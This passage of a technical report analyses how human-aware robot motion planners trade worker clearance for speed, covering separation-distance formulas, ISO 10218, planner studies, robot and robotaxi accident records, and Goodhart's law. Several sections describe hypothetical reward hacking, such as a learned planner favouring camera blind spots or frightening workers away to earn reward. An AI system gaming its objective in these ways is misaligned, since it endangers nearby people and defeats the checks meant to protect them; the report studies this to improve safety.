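With the same braking force, halving the arm's speed reduces the required separation distance to 0.79 metres, while doubling it increases the distance to 2.22 metres. Slower sensing also increases the distance. If the vision system needs another tenth of a second to recognise a person, the person and the arm move another 26 centimetres closer together before braking begins.

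These distances are large compared with the ones at the fixture. Even an arm that is barely moving must stay 46 centimetres from the worker, because she can walk 16 centimetres in the time the robot takes to react and the last three terms add 30. The plan that minimised the original fixture cost had the gripper arrive when her hands were 14 centimetres away, which speed and separation monitoring would not permit. Where hands and gripper have to share a space that small, engineers can instead use power and force limiting, which allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can press or strike.

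### The current standard

In 2025 ISO revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 2, which covers robot cells and applications, now has a clause on speed and separation monitoring. The British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), is identical to the international text and replaces the 2011 version. European standards bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw national standards that conflict with it.

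The requirements of the 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, seem to have moved into Part 2 of the new standard, but ISO does not seem to have withdrawn the older document. The Robot Report, a trade publication, says the new standard consolidates the specification, and IBF Solutions, a consultancy, reports that its content has moved into Part 2. But ISO (2025) still describes Part 2 as complementing the specification, and the American standards store sells all three documents together as ANSI's *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2* package.

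Following the standard is one voluntary way to meet the EU's Machinery Directive. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, regulators presume that a machine built to it meets the parts of the directive that it covers. Part 2 has a clause on verifying the parameter settings of safety functions. This matters here because entering a stopping time or walking speed that is too low in the formula shortens the separation distance without visibly changing the cell.

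### If the worker stands still

More than half of the 1.19-metre protective separation distance allows for the worker walking towards the arm, which she rarely does. If a predictor forecasts that she will stand still for the next 0.4 seconds, $S_h$ drops to zero and the distance shrinks to 0.55 metres. The 0.64-metre reduction depends entirely on the prediction, since the robot brakes no harder and the sensors are no more accurate.

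There is commercial pressure to save that space. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* reports that engineers typically fix the robot's speed to suit the most dangerous situation possible at a workplace, which lengthens every cycle. It proposes locating people with neural networks and running the robot as fast as their actual positions allow. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* recommends keeping the protective distance as short as possible to avoid unnecessary braking.

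Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022), in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, rearrange the separation formula to give the fastest speed at which the robot may approach a person at distance $S$:

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{v_h^2+(a_sT_r)^2-2a_s(C-S)}-a_sT_r-v_h$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot, $T_r$ is the reaction time and $a_s$ is the robot's deceleration. Their $C$ is a single allowance for uncertainty, which would be 0.30 metres for the example arm. The table applies the formula to that arm.

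| Distance to the worker (metres) | Speed limit if she may approach at 1.6 m/s | Speed limit if she stands still |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0 | 0.75 m/s |
| 0.55 | 0.15 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.80 | 0.52 m/s | 1.52 m/s |
| 1.19 | 1.00 m/s | 2.13 m/s |

When the worker is 0.55 metres from the arm, the arm moves nearly seven times as fast if she is assumed to stand still. If she instead steps forward at 1.6 metres per second, and the controller orders a stop as she starts, they collide about 0.22 seconds later, with the arm still moving at 0.6 metres per second.

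Measuring her speed helps, but a reading of zero doesn't show how far she will move in the 0.4 seconds the arm takes to stop. A person can't go from rest to a brisk walk instantly, so an engineer could reasonably allow for less than 0.64 metres. If she accelerates at 4 metres per second squared, for instance, she covers 0.32 metres while the arm is stopping, and the protective distance is 0.87 metres. That figure relies on a limit to how fast people can start moving, which is safer than relying on a forecast that this worker won't move.

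### Turning the rule into a path cost

Faroni and colleagues object that the weights on proximity penalties are arbitrary and that such penalties don't account for delays caused by safety slowdowns. Their planner minimises expected travel time, including the time the robot loses when the separation rule slows it down.

The planner divides a path into short segments. For each one it computes the time the robot would take with nobody around, $t_l$, and multiplies it by a delay factor $\lambda_l$:

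$$c=\sum_l t_l\,\lambda_l,\qquad \lambda_l=\max\!\left(\frac{v^{rh}_l}{v_{\max,l}},\,1\right)$$

Without the rule, the robot would approach the person at speed $v^{rh}_l$, but the rule permits only $v_{\max,l}$. If $v^{rh}_l$ is twice $v_{\max,l}$, the segment takes twice as long under the rule.

Suppose the direct route to a part is a metre long and keeps the arm heading towards a worker about 0.80 metres away. Slowed to 0.52 metres per second, the arm takes 1.9 seconds. A detour of 1.5 metres that stays clear of her takes 1.5 seconds at full speed, so the planner chooses it. The planner's cost has no term for injury, and the arm avoids her only because moving near her is slower. This is a neat way to align speed with safety, provided that the planner predicts the slowdown correctly.

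The planner can also work with an uncertain forecast. It divides the workspace into small cubes, each with a probability that a person will occupy it, and calculates how much the robot would have to slow down for a person in each cube. When several cubes are occupied at once, the one that requires the greatest slowdown determines the speed. The planner therefore ranks the cubes from worst to best and averages their delay factors, weighting each by the chance that its cube is occupied and all the worse ones are empty. In the paper's nine-cube example, the worst cube would triple the travel time and has a 70% chance of being occupied, and the expected delay factor is about 2.8.

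Faroni and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated three-jointed arm, comparing it with a planner that looked only for the shortest path. Both used the same run-time speed limiter. With a person standing still and an uncertainty allowance of 0.2 metres, the human-aware paths were 30% longer on average but took 19% less time. The robot completed 98.5% of its movements, compared with 90.1% for the shortest-path planner. The other movements failed because the planner found no path or the robot had to make a safety stop. With an allowance of 0.5 metres, the time saving shrank to 11% and the completion rates fell to 82.9% and 67.5%.

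In another simulation, the person's position changed during the test. A version of the planner that relied on a single known position completed 86% of the movements, while the version that used probabilities completed 93%. Allowing for uncertainty therefore halved the failures, and travel times were almost the same.

### Gaps that a time-minimising planner could use

In their experiments, Faroni and colleagues set the person's speed to zero because they considered it hard to predict during planning. In the example above, the direct route would then appear to need no slowdown and take 1.0 second, so the planner would choose it over the detour. If the run-time limiter allows for a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second, the arm slows down, and the only loss is that the trip takes 1.9 seconds instead of 1.5. If the limiter also assumes a speed of zero, the arm passes the worker at full speed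 with 0.80 metres of separation, where the full rule requires 1.19. The paper uses the same formula for the planner and the limiter, but does not make clear whether the limiter kept a walking speed.

The paper's formula has a subtler gap when the arm moves sideways. It calculates braking time from the robot's speed towards the person, which is zero if the arm sweeps across in front of her at 1.0 metre per second without getting nearer. The formula then allows for her walking only during the reaction time and requires a separation of 0.46 metres. But the arm still takes 0.4 seconds to stop, and she can walk 0.64 metres in that time, so the six-term sum requires 0.94 metres. A planner that minimises travel time may favour such sweeps because they carry no predicted delay, and a limiter built on the same formula wouldn't slow them either. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because few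 real movements are purely sideways and the method applies the limit to whichever part of the arm approaches her fastest.

The averaging also treats the occupancy of each cube as independent. If a person is certain to be in one of two cubes, with a 50% chance of each, the formula gives a 25% chance that both are empty, so a route near those cubes would look quicker than it is.

When the robot has a choice of goals, the full calculation can take too long, so Faroni and colleagues use an approximation. It adds the path length to a weighted delay factor calculated only for the final position. In simulation it was almost as good as the full method, and both roughly halved travel time when the arm could choose among 20 goals. But it ignores the person along the way, which they acknowledge is a drawback. It therefore does not penalise a shortcut that passes close to the person to reach a goal on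 their far side. It also brings back a weight that someone has to choose.

These gaps follow from the equations, and Faroni and colleagues did not look for or report a planner that exploited them. Their simulations do demonstrate the effect of ordinary prediction error. The planner that relied on one known position more often chose paths that the person then blocked. These mistakes resulted in failed movements because the limiter was running, and could have resulted in collisions without it.

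### A planner rewarded for needing fewer detours

*A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation* (Liu, de Winter and colleagues, 2025) is about a different decision, which job the robot should do next. In its setup, a person and a robot arm pick blocks off the same table and drop them in a bin. A task planner trained by reinforcement learning chooses where the arm should pick, and a separate motion planner finds a path there.

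The motion planner repeatedly checks the next few points on the path against the current positions of the person's arms, and computes a new path only if one of those points is blocked. A check takes about 25 microseconds, but replanning is slow. When Liu and colleagues raised the replanning rate, the gripper travelled further because it kept changing direction, and the planner failed more often because it ran out of time to find a path.

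They therefore train the task planner to choose blocks that the arm can reach without much replanning. Its reward for each choice is

$$r=\alpha_0\,[\text{task achieved}]-\alpha_1\,[\text{collision}]-\alpha_2\,n-\alpha_3\,d$$

where $n$ is the number of times the motion planner had to replan, $d$ is the distance between the chosen position and the nearest remaining block, and the weights $\alpha$ are set by hand. The planner sees the table as a grid of ten by ten squares, marked with the remaining blocks and the person's arms.

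After more than 800 simulated rounds of training, the planner chose blocked positions less often and had to replan less often. Liu and colleagues ran it 20 times against each of three simpler strategies, which picked blocks at random, in a fixed order, or according to which was available. The trained planner did best on both measures. It also coped better than the fixed order when the simulated arms moved across the whole table instead of staying in one area. They showed it working on a real Franka arm beside a person, but they made all their comparisons in simulation.

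Although the paper is about safe cooperation, its reward does not include the protective separation distance. It uses the number of replans as a proxy for interference with the person. A path that passes a centimetre from the person's forearm gets the same reward as one that passes a metre away, if neither requires replanning. A planner trained with this reward could also raise its score by favouring places where the camera tends to lose sight of the person's arms, because the motion planner doesn't replan around an arm it can't detect. The paper's planner couldn't learn to do this because it was trained in simulation, where the arms' positions were always known.

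The simulated arms did not react to the robot, so the planner also could not learn to scare people away. If training continued on a factory floor, a robot that frightened people away from the blocks would need fewer replans and earn a higher reward. Liu and colleagues did not observe this behaviour, and their experiment could not have produced it.

The task planner cannot override the collision check, so the robot won't follow a planned path through the detected position of a person's arm. But the check only compares the robot's planned positions with the person's current position. It doesn't test whether the robot could stop in time if the person moved. Liu and colleagues describe no speed limit based on the distance between the robot and the person, so a factory using their planner would also need speed and separation monitoring or another protective function.

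### Trials with people

Two experiments put people beside a robot whose planner used information about their current or past positions. Both found benefits, but neither reports the minimum distance between the robot and a person.

Faroni and colleagues tested their planner in a manufacturing cell that had a six-jointed Universal Robots arm mounted upside down and two cameras monitoring the workspace. The robot moved 16 objects from a table into boxes while a person assembled mechanical parts nearby. Ten participants each did the task once with the human-aware planner and once with the shortest-path planner, in random order and without knowing which was running.

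| Measure | Human-aware planner | Shortest-path planner |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's time for 16 objects | 135 seconds | 166 seconds |
| Person's time for the assembly work | 109 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Robot's average speed, as a share of full speed | 91% | 79% |
| Average distance between person and robot | 1.07 metres | 0.96 metres |

The robot finished 19% sooner and stayed 11 centimetres further away on average. The difference in the participants' times was not significant. The reduction in robot time is convincing for a small study, but the difference in distance is less convincing because it is smaller than the shortest-path planner's standard deviation of 15 centimetres.

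Average distance is also a poor measure of danger. If the arm spent 1% of those 135 seconds 10 centimetres from someone, the average would fall by only about a centimetre. A safety comparison needs the shortest distance in each trial, ideally with the robot's speed at that moment, since a slow arm at 30 centimetres may be safer than a fast one at 60.

The trial used the approximate version of the planner, which accounts for the person only at the goal. Much of the benefit probably came from the order in which the arm picked up the objects, since the planner could leave the ones near the person until she had moved. To forecast her position, the planner reduced her to one point at the centre of her detected shape, averaged that point over the last second, and assumed she would stay there. An outstretched hand can be more than half a metre from the centre of the body. If she is walking at 1.6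 metres per second, a one-second average puts her 80 centimetres behind where she is. Such a forecast can help a planner choose a part of the table away from the person, but it would be a poor basis for shortening the protective distance.

Hayne, Luo and Berenson, in *Considering Avoidance and Consistency in Motion Planning for Human-Robot Manipulation*, used a person's past movements rather than a forecast of the next one. They had noticed that people who repeatedly reach into the same space settle into separate "lanes", one reaching low over the table and the other reaching higher. Their planner counts how often the person's body has occupied each small cube of the workspace and adds a penalty for moving the robot through frequently occupied ones. In one version, a further penalty makes the robot more likely to repeat its earlier paths so that people can learn them.

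The task made interference easy to see. Each of 11 participants placed two moulds on targets near a PR2 robot while the robot reached towards positions near the participant. Each mould had a ping-pong ball balanced on top. An attempt succeeded if both moulds ended up on their targets and neither ball fell off. Every participant made 20 attempts with each of three planners, and in half of those attempts the robot reached into the area the participant was using.

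| Planner | Average time per attempt | Failed attempts out of 220 | Average planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path, ignoring the person | 6.94 seconds | 31 | 4.3 milliseconds |
| Avoids the person's lanes | 6.62 seconds | 15 | 6.8 seconds |
| Avoids the lanes and repeats its own paths | 6.71 seconds | 9 | 15.4 seconds |

Predictability helped only when the robot stayed out of the person's way. The straight path was perfectly predictable because it never changed for a given task, but people failed more than three times as often with it as with the planner that combined both costs. On the straight path, the robot's arm sometimes covered the target and the person had to wait.

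The differences in time per attempt are small compared with the variation of about 1.2 seconds, and they exclude planning time. The best planner took 15 seconds to plan a movement that lasted less than seven, so a factory would lose far more time than it gained unless the robot planned during other work or the software became much faster. The failures are better evidence of a benefit, although a dropped ball shows that the person's work was disturbed and is only loosely related to her risk of injury.

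In both trials, the planners used information about people to give them more room. If the information was wrong, the robot took a needless detour or got in the way as often as it would have with no information. The calculation with the worker who stands still uses a forecast to give the worker less room, so an error can injure someone. The trials therefore support using predictions to choose paths and tasks, but they offer no evidence that a predictor is accurate enough to reduce the protective separation distance.

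Even a planner designed to give people more room can end up taking space from them if it learns from people who are already avoiding the robot. Hayne and colleagues recorded where each person moved while the robot worked alongside. They added a cost for entering that space rather than treating it as a solid obstacle, partly because people can adapt to the robot. Suppose the arm passes through a space a few times and the worker starts to avoid it. The count of her movements there stops growing while the counts elsewhere rise, so the cost of using that space falls relative to the others. The planner also favours repeating earlier motions, which makes the robot more likely to keep using the space. Hayne and colleagues don't report this happening over their 20 attempts. An earlier method from Berenson's group learned from people working alone, which avoids the problem but leaves out their reactions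 to the robot.

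## What injury and accident records show

Nobody seems to have traced a recorded injury to a planner that exploited its cost function or its prediction of a person. Accident databases, investigation reports and news coverage up to October 2026 describe many people hurt by robots, but they rarely explain how the robot chose its movement. The closest case is the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators published what the self-driving car had predicted about her in the last six seconds before it hit her.

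### People inside robot cells

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old American worker entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to check the repair. The worker watched the three robots complete two cycles, then stepped into one robot's pod during the third. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, where a probe pierced the skull. This account comes from The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. The register's source is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

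Nothing in the account suggests that the robot predicted anyone's movements, and it had apparently just made the same motion twice. A planner that misjudged where the worker would stand could have caused the same injury, but in this case the worker needed somewhere to watch from that the arms couldn't reach.

In June 2017, another worker entered a cell to adjust some guide rails. The robot started its cycle and pinned the worker against a conveyor, puncturing the worker's chest, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot*. The robot seems to have been running a fixed program with no model of people, although the entry doesn't describe the software. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* explains that most industrial robots work this way, carrying out the movements that engineers programmed, whatever is in the way. Such a robot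 doesn't compare plans, so it has no predicted cost to exploit.

A fenced cell protects people only if nobody is inside when the robot starts. In September 2026, a robot stopped at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea, and two workers went underneath to inspect it. Police believe that one of them came out, thought his colleague had left too, and restarted the machine, according to Seoul Shinmun's *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져* (2026). The colleague died four days later. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동* (Seol, 2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the workers had instructions to leave and the man who died stayed to tidy products on a pallet. In both accounts a person, not the robot's software, wrongly judged that the cell was empty.

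Even a report that a robot moved unexpectedly is weak evidence of a planning failure. Ronald Adams died at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan in April 2025, when a robot arm pinned him to a conveyor. Two days earlier, a worker had reported that the robot system moved while in a trial mode, according to Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, which relays court documents obtained by the Detroit News. His widow's lawsuit alleges that someone had used a special key to bypass a safety mechanism, which let Adams work on a machine while the arm beside it could still move. The machine's supplier blames Stellantis's working procedures, and neither explanation involves a planner.

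### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's logs. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

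| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately static and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
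| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer possible; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm and the start of a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, at more than 100 metres. The perception error was that the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. This led to a prediction error, because the software discarded the record of her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it couldn't work out that she was walking across the road. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

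Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. The company told the NTSB that the revised system would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). That is Uber's estimate, but it fits the timeline, since a few seconds of tracking would have shown which way the pedestrian was going.

The braking delay was deliberate. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. If braking within those limits still could not prevent a crash after that second,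 the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking as hard as the limits allowed to make the impact less severe.

By a rough calculation, the limits on how sharply the car could brake mattered more than the one-second delay. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 miles per hour. If it had braked at once but within the limits, the braking would have built up so slowly that the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour, compared with the actual 39. Police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, even after a lag of a fifth of a second, it would have hit her at about 15 miles per hour.

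The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking down at her phone, not the prediction or the braking design. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's known limitations, including the failure to predict Herzberg's path.

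The plan made 1.5 seconds before impact resembles the failures described in earlier sections. The car planned to pass to the right of a woman it predicted would stay still, but three-tenths of a second later her movement had made that plan impossible. The timeline gives no planned clearance, so it is unclear whether the plan had zero margin. The software based its forecasts on an object's class, apparent goal and past positions, and the NTSB's description doesn't list the car's own candidate plans among the inputs. If the forecasts didn't depend on those plans, every candidate faced the same wrong forecast, as at the fixture, and the search could not exploit it. The crash shows how much harm a planner can do by acting on a bad prediction, but it is not evidence of model exploitation.

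### Robotaxis in 2026

In May 2026, American regulators announced an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi company whose cars had been in 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin since the start of December. One crash allegedly caused a minor injury. The investigators wrote that the crashes "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", as quoted in the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. That comes close to describing a planner that leaves too little room.

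Some of the Avride cars changed lanes into other vehicles, as a planner that expected people to give way might do. That expectation wouldn't explain why other Avride cars hit stationary objects. A perception fault or poor control could explain both kinds of crash, but the published descriptions don't establish the cause.

Two recalls by Waymo, another robotaxi company, show how similar behaviour can have different causes. In the first, the software detected flooded roads and slowed the cars but still let them drive into the water, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Since the software had detected the hazard, the fault was probably in the decision to continue. It may have assigned too low a cost to entering water, or it may have underestimated the depth.

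The second recall followed at least 13 incidents in which cars drove onto closed freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo plans to update the software to detect and avoid construction zones, which suggests that perception was at least part of the problem. Neither recall involved a reported injury.

A Waymo car injured a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, and Waymo says the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. A planner can allow for people hidden from its sensors by driving more slowly past parked cars, even though no predictor could have forecast this child's path before the sensors detected anyone. Investigators would therefore need to know how the software weighted that risk against the lost time.

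### Why the lack of cases is weak evidence

Few robots could have failed in this way. Hackaday reports at least 61 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2015. If one robot in a thousand had planned its movements around people during those years, and these robots had been as deadly as the rest, the expected number of deaths they caused over the whole period would be about 0.06. If they had been ten times as deadly, the expected number would be about 0.6, and there would still be a better than even chance that they caused no deaths.

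Injury records cover more events but leave out the information that would identify the cause. *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* describes the reports OSHA publishes, which contain employers' accounts of amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions from 32 of 54 American states and territories. Researchers can sort them by type of injury, source, event and part of the body. If the arm at the fixture crushed the worker's finger after a bad forecast, the report would look much like one for a fixed-program robot. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* notes from OSHA data that finger injuries are common in accidents with stationary robots. If the arm only bruised her hand, there would be no severe injury report.

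In *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, South Korean researchers studied 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019. They inferred root causes from details such as the type of accident, the injured body part and the work procedure. Such details can reveal a missing guard or a careless restart, but not which other movements a planner considered or what it predicted the operator would do.

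### Injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses

The best-known statistics on robots and injuries concern the pace of human work. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared Amazon warehouses that use robots with conventional ones. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones.

Severe injuries were those that made people miss work, such as broken bones. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) lists sprains and repetitive-motion problems among the non-severe injuries, which often led to lighter duties but no absence. The data came partly from 2016 to 2019 records of more than 150 warehouses, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). An earlier working paper used data from more than 140 warehouses up to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse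 Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

The decrease in severe injuries makes sense if robots take over heavy lifting and long walks. Burtch and colleagues attribute the increase in non-severe injuries at least partly to faster work. That increase was especially large in busy periods such as Prime Day, as one would expect if pace were the cause. In online posts, workers at robotic sites described the job as less physically tiring but more repetitive, and some reported picking targets two to three times as high as at conventional sites. Nobody independently verified those posts. The comparison is also observational, so other differences between the two kinds of warehouse could explain part of the result.

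An earlier investigation by the news organisation Reveal found that serious injuries were about 50% more common at robotic sites, but it counted job restrictions as well as days off, as Up News Info's *Amazon warehouse robots 'increase staff injuries'* (2020) explains. Its "serious" injuries therefore included many that Burtch and colleagues would call non-severe, so the result may be compatible with their finding that severe injuries were less common. For example, if a conventional warehouse had three non-severe injuries for every severe one, 40% fewer severe and 77% more non-severe injuries would make the total at a robotic warehouse 48% higher.

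Engadget's *Amazon ignored internal studies on injuries, Senate investigation claims* reports that a US Senate committee found Amazon's own research had linked work speed to injury. One internal study estimated how many repetitive motions a worker could make before the risk became substantial, and found that the quotas required more than that. Executives decided not to relax the pace. Amazon replied that the documents, from 2020 and 2021, were out of date.

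Amazon rejects the claim that its growing number of robots makes work less safe. It reports that between 2019 and 2025 its worldwide rate of recordable injuries fell by 43%, and its rate of injuries that require time off fell by 70%. But the company doesn't separate robotic sites from conventional ones, and the declines could come from better equipment or training everywhere, so the figures neither confirm nor refute that robotic sites are less safe than conventional ones.

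None of this is evidence about a motion planner's cost function. Many of Amazon's mobile robots work in restricted areas and bring shelves to people, so a picker can strain her shoulder without any robot coming near her. The pressure to work fast comes from a throughput target that managers set for the workplace. Similarly, if the arm at the fixture collected brackets faster and the station's manager raised the quota to match, the pace could injure the worker's wrist even if the arm always kept a generous distance from her. A lower quota might prevent that injury, but fixing the planner's proximity penalty would not.

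### What a record would need to contain

To identify a planning failure, investigators need to know what information the planner had when it chose a plan. The Tempe logs came closest to recording this, because they included the predicted paths along with the car's planned and executed actions. A fuller record would add the margin each plan was meant to leave, the separate cost terms for time, effort, proximity and conflict, and some of the rejected plans with their costs. Investigators could then distinguish between different causes of the same injury.

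| Cause | What the log would show |
|---|---|
| Fixed program | No forecast of the person |
| Perception error | A wrong position or classification for the person |
| Prediction error | Correct measurements, followed by a wrong predicted path |
| Badly set cost function | A correct forecast, and a safer plan rejected because it took slightly longer |
| Reliance on people giving way | A forecast in which the person moves because of the robot's plan, and a person who didn't |
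| Model exploitation | Over many cycles, chosen plans that turn out worse than the predictor's ordinary error would explain |

Model exploitation is the hardest to prove, because a single wrong forecast could be due to chance. Investigators would have to compare the predicted clearance with the actual clearance over many cycles, including those without injuries.

Logging the forecasts would take little storage. At the fixture, a forecast of one hand's position over forty steps, updated ten times a second, would produce less than 150 megabytes in an eight-hour shift. Companies may be reluctant to share the logs, since an injured worker's lawyers could use them.

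A factory could use these records before anyone is injured. With a conflict penalty of 100 seconds, the arm in the earlier calculation would come into contact with the worker's hands nearly once a shift unless something else stopped it. If a separation monitor stopped the arm each time and the station logged every stop, engineers would have about ninety cases after a hundred shifts in which to compare the forecast with what the worker did.

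## The same failure in other optimised systems

Injury records contain no confirmed case of a robot planner exploiting its cost function or its forecasts. But researchers have measured the same kind of failure in simulated traffic and language models, and theorists have worked out some of the conditions that produce it. In each case, a system optimises a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what its designers want.

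### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from French-colonial Hanoi, where officials who wanted fewer rats paid a bounty for each tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

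*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. At the fixture, the cost function is a proxy for what the designers want and the forecast is a proxy for what the worker will do, and either link can break.

In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for the best score also selects for lucky errors, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. This form fits the fixture well if forecast errors vary from plan to plan, but poorly if the predictor ignores the arm's plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, since a Bayesian adjustment corrects for it. The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* expresses doubt that it belongs under Goodhart's law.

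The extremal form occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range where people observed the proxy to work. If the arm reaches the bracket between 2.5 and 4.0 seconds, the worker's hands are at least half a metre away, and every tenth of a second saved is a real improvement. Engineers who tested only those arrival times would conclude that a lower cost always means a better plan. But the plan that minimises the original cost function arrives outside that range, at 2.1 seconds, when her hands are 14 centimetres from the gripper. The word "extremal" fits less well here, because arriving at 2.1 seconds does not look unusual. Many of the failing plans in the world-model experiments looked ordinary too.

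A causal failure happens when a system acts on a correlation and the action breaks it. Suppose the predictor was trained on recordings of an older program that started the arm only after a sensor showed that the worker had finished. Her hands were always clear when the arm was moving. A predictor that takes the arm's plan as an input could learn that a moving arm means clear hands, and the planner would then send the arm in early. But in the recordings the arm moved because she had finished, so starting it sooner doesn't make her finish sooner. The example fits this kind of failure less well if she does pull back when the arm approaches, because the prediction is then partly right.

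The adversarial form needs a second agent whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the metric. The fixture is a poor example because the worker has no reason to mislead the planner. A better example would be a supplier who tuned the predictor to the recordings in the factory's acceptance test. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where someone gives an agent the metric as its goal and the agent's optimisation worsens a regressional or extremal failure. If the planner counts as an agent, most of the failures above are also adversarial, which supports the criticism in the blog post that the category is too broad.

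### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what happens to things that people value but the objective omits. In their model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, and people always prefer more of each. A robot optimises a proxy that depends on only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum $b_i$, and a shared resource limits the total. This limit is $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and rises with every attribute, so giving up a little of one attribute always makes room for a little more of another.

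The proxy must also be continuous and rise with each attribute that it includes. If the robot optimises it fully and the state settles at some point $s^*$, then

$$s_k^*=b_k\quad\text{for every omitted attribute }k$$

If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the score, so the original state could not have been the highest-scoring one.

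One of their examples is a recommender system that divides a limited budget among advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, and the total value is the sum of the amounts. An even split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement as a proxy, it gives about 7.1 to each of those two and nothing to diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1.

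At the fixture, let $m$ be the clearance in seconds between the worker's predicted exit at 2.0 seconds and the gripper's arrival. Let $x$ be the time saved out of the four-second horizon. Since the gripper arrives at $2+m$ seconds, the two share a fixed amount of time:

$$x+m\le 2$$

A cost function that counts only time rewards $x$ and ignores $m$. Each tenth of a second of clearance the planner gives up saves the same amount of time, so $m$ falls to its floor. If a rule forbids predicted contact, the floor is zero and the result is a zero-margin plan. The 20-centimetre rule sets the floor at about 0.17 seconds. With no rule, the only limit is the arm's one-second travel time, and the gripper arrives one second before her hands leave.

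Both main assumptions can fail in practice. An arm that starts too far from the fixture gains nothing by giving up clearance, and a planner that stops searching early may return a plan that keeps some clearance, though not reliably.

Reaching the floor isn't necessarily harmful, but a second theorem gives conditions under which it is. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. At the fixture, a floor of 0.17 seconds might be acceptable if the forecast is very good, but a floor of minus one second is not, because the arm saves at most a second and injures someone.

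The first theorem doesn't apply when the objective includes clearance but gives it too little weight. The proof relies on the robot being able to give up the omitted attribute without penalty. With a penalty of $w/d$, which grows as the gap $d$ shrinks, the planner stops reducing the gap when the time saved no longer outweighs the added penalty. Cutting $w$ from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks the gap from 30 centimetres to about 9, which is too close but is still a compromise between time and distance. A low weight can push clearance all the way to its floor, as it did for conflict penalties under 0.75 seconds of work, but this depends on the numbers, whereas the theorem holds for any weights on the attributes that the proxy includes.

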